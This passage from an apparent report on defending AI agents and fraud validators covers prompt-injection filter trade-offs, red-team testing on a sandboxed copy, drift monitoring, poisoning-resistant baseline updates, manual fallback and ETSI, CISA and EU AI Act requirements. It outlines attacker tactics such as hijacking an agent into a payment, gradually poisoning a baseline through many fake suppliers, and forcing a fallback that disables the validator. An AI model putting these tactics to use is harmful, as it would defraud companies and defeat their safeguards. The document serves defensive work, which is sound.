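In every 100 attacked cases on Qwen, the filter prevented about 3 successful attacks, but the agent completed 21 fewer of the users' tasks. Dhouib and colleagues rightly use the Gemma figures to warn against reading attack success by itself. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm a successful attack does compared with an unfinished task. If a hijacked payment costs the company £50,000 and an unfinished task takes a clerk ten minutes, the company should use the filter. For an agent that only summarises articles, the same filter may do more harm than good.

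Training a model to resist attacks can also make it worse at other tasks. Doubling the training steps of SecAlign++, a rival defence, on a Nemotron model reduced successful attacks from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a test of short programming problems fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. An operator who looked only at security results would have chosen the version trained for longer.

ETSI's guide recommends testing whether human reviewers can tell real fraud from false positives among the transactions they see. The company could do this by adding known test frauds to the review queue. Suppose the validator flags 80 of 100 attacks and reviewers recognise 60% of those. They stop 48, so 52 attacks go on to the next check, although the validator missed only 20.

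The company should run the attacks on a copy of the system that can't move real money and count how many produce a payment order that the payment system would execute. Multiplying the failure rates of separate checks is a poor substitute, because an invoice that an attacker has made to look ordinary may get past both the validator and the reviewer for the same reason.

### What to watch between tests

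Any change to the model, the validator, the prompt, the agent's tools or the software that extracts text from files can invalidate the test results. A new group of users or a new kind of document can too. The company should keep its test sets and rerun them after each change. In an example from ETSI's guide, a chatbot's operator switches to a new major version of the underlying language model and uses automated tests to confirm that the safeguards still work.

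Honest inputs drift without warning, so a fixed baseline becomes outdated. In ETSI's examples, the fraud-detection company monitors drift because its model learns from live data, while the chatbot company takes no action because it doesn't train on what users type. That reasoning is too narrow for a validator, because one that never learns is the most certain to become outdated.

Several statistics are worth comparing with their values at the last full test.

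| Statistic | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of inputs flagged, by group | Honest inputs have changed, or an attack is under way |
| Each group's share of all inputs | A group that the baseline under-represents is growing |
| Share of scores close to the threshold | False alarms are about to rise |
| Share of investigated alarms that prove false | The threshold no longer suits the inputs |
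| Frauds found in a random sample of accepted inputs | Attacks are getting through |
| How much the model relies on each feature | Fraudsters have learned to disguise one of them |

ETSI's example for the last row is a model that suddenly relies less on a transaction's location, perhaps because fraudsters have started to hide where they are.

Auditing accepted inputs takes a lot of work, and a clean audit can still miss attacks. If the company checks 300 of the roughly 3,000 invoices it accepted in a month and finds no fraud, up to 1% of the 3,000, or about 30 invoices, could still be fraudulent.

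A statistic that summarises a whole distribution can miss a change that matters. Credit scorers often use the population stability index, which divides scores into bands and compares the share in each:

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ) ln(aᵢ / bᵢ)

bᵢ is the share of baseline scores in band i, and aᵢ is the current share. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little has changed. In the new-supplier example, with bands divided at −1, 0, 1 and 2, the index is only 0.06, yet the company's false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 3.7%. Most of the distribution has barely moved, but the share of scores above 2, close to the threshold, has tripled.

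The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, would detect this shift with 3,000 invoices in each set but probably not with 300. With millions of inputs, it would detect differences too small to matter. The test can show that the data have changed, but it doesn't measure whether the validator still works.

Alarm levels also have to suit the expected volume. In one of ETSI's examples, a 20% spike in fraud signals triggers an investigation. The invoice company expects about 30 false alarms a month, so a 20% rise would be 36, and it would see that many or more by chance in about one month in six. A limit of 46, three standard deviations above the average, would rarely trigger by accident and would still catch the jump to 112 when new suppliers arrive. For a service with 10,000 false alarms a day, a 20% threshold is far too lax, because a 5%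 rise is already five standard deviations.

### Updating the baseline without admitting an attacker's data

When honest inputs have changed, the company has to update the baseline, and an attacker may be waiting for it to do so. The company should sample rejected inputs as well as accepted ones and check each one against independent records before adding it to the baseline. Some frauds will pass that check and be discovered only later. Waiting, say, 90 days before adding the inputs gives the company time to remove those frauds.

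Capping each sender's share of the baseline limits gradual manipulation. If no supplier may provide more than 1% of a shared baseline, then by the earlier formula one dishonest supplier can move the average by only 0.025 standard deviations. The cap fails if the attacker can register as 20 suppliers, so its effectiveness depends on how carefully the company checks new suppliers.

Before the new baseline goes live, the company should run the old and new versions on the same two test sets, one of known attacks and one of honest inputs. If the new version accepts attacks that the old one caught, someone should find out why before approving it. The company should also keep several earlier versions. ETSI's guide recommends backing up the latest clean dataset and model, but the latest version that seems clean may already contain the attacker's data.

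During the 90-day wait, the validator would wrongly reject about 250 more invoices than it was designed to, most of them from new suppliers. Staff can release these by hand, which is tedious but safer than using the newest data in the baseline immediately.

### When to fall back to manual processing

The company should decide in advance what will make it stop relying on the validator, because the people deciding during an incident will be under pressure to keep processing invoices. Reasonable triggers include a confirmed attack that got through, an alarm rate that goes beyond its limit and is still unexplained a day later, and an untested change to the model or baseline.

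CISA recommends failsafe mechanisms that return AI-enabled industrial processes to traditional automation or manual control. For the invoice company, traditional automation could mean a simple program that pays an invoice only when the purchase order, delivery record and registered account all match, and holds the rest. In ETSI's guide, the fraud-detection company uses manual processes after a poisoning attack until it can restore a tested version of the model.

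By the earlier estimate, checking every payment by hand would take the company 200 hours a month, which it could manage for a while. A service with a million inputs a day would need more than 33,000 hours of checking a day, even at two minutes each, so it has to plan a reduced service, such as an agent that can read and answer but can't pay or send anything.

Staff may also have forgotten how to do the work by hand. CISA warns that relying on AI can erode manual skills, and suggests training people to check the AI's outputs against other sensors or their own senses. The invoice company could test its staff by having them process invoices by hand for a day now and then.

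An attacker could try to trigger the fallback by sending enough suspicious invoices to set off the alarm. If the operator responds by switching off the validator and paying whatever arrives, the attack succeeds. In manual mode, the operator should hold any payment that nobody has checked, even if some suppliers wait longer for their money.

### What official texts require

The most detailed official text is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). ETSI adopted it as a European Standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. In the title, "baseline" means a minimum set of requirements, not reference data. Compliance with such standards is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

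ETSI's standards require developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and to check and sanitise data and inputs when designing the model. Operators must also test a system before deploying it, and anyone who plans to use a released model must rerun evaluations on it. The invoice company would therefore have to rerun evaluations on a detector it had downloaded instead of relying on the published score.

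The standard recommends, but does not require, many of the measures that protect a validator over time. Operators should analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by drift, and be able to restore a known good state. Developers should retest after major updates. The standard sets no sample size, false-positive rate or attack budget, and it neither requires nor recommends evidence that a baseline is representative.

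The accompanying guide, which ETSI wrote for an earlier version of the standard, recommends training data that is "clean, unbiased, and aligned with model objectives". An operator could read "unbiased" as including representativeness, but the advice is about training data. Certifying compliance with the standard is not easy either. An ETSI announcement carried by Wired-Gov in January 2026 said that the method for assessing conformity was still in development and that the UK government would soon align its own code of practice with the standard.

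Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is legally binding but covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life and, where appropriate, include measures against inputs designed to make the model err. The Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so the invoice company's fraud model would probably fall outside Article 15.

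The article is in force, but its duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 15 does not mention a validator's baseline. Article 10 comes closer by requiring training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. There, "validation" means tuning a model during development, not checking live inputs. The requirement would therefore apply indirectly to a baseline that reuses the provider's training data, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a baseline collected separately.

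CISA's guidance for industrial systems attributes drift to new data that the model's initial training data doesn't represent, and it recommends comprehensive datasets and regular validation of models. But the guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require infrastructure operators to show that a baseline is representative.

A buyer can fill this gap with a contract. ETSI's standard already requires due diligence on outside providers. As part of that, the invoice company could ask a validator's vendor for false-positive rates by group, the number of examples behind each rate, and the dates when the vendor collected those examples.
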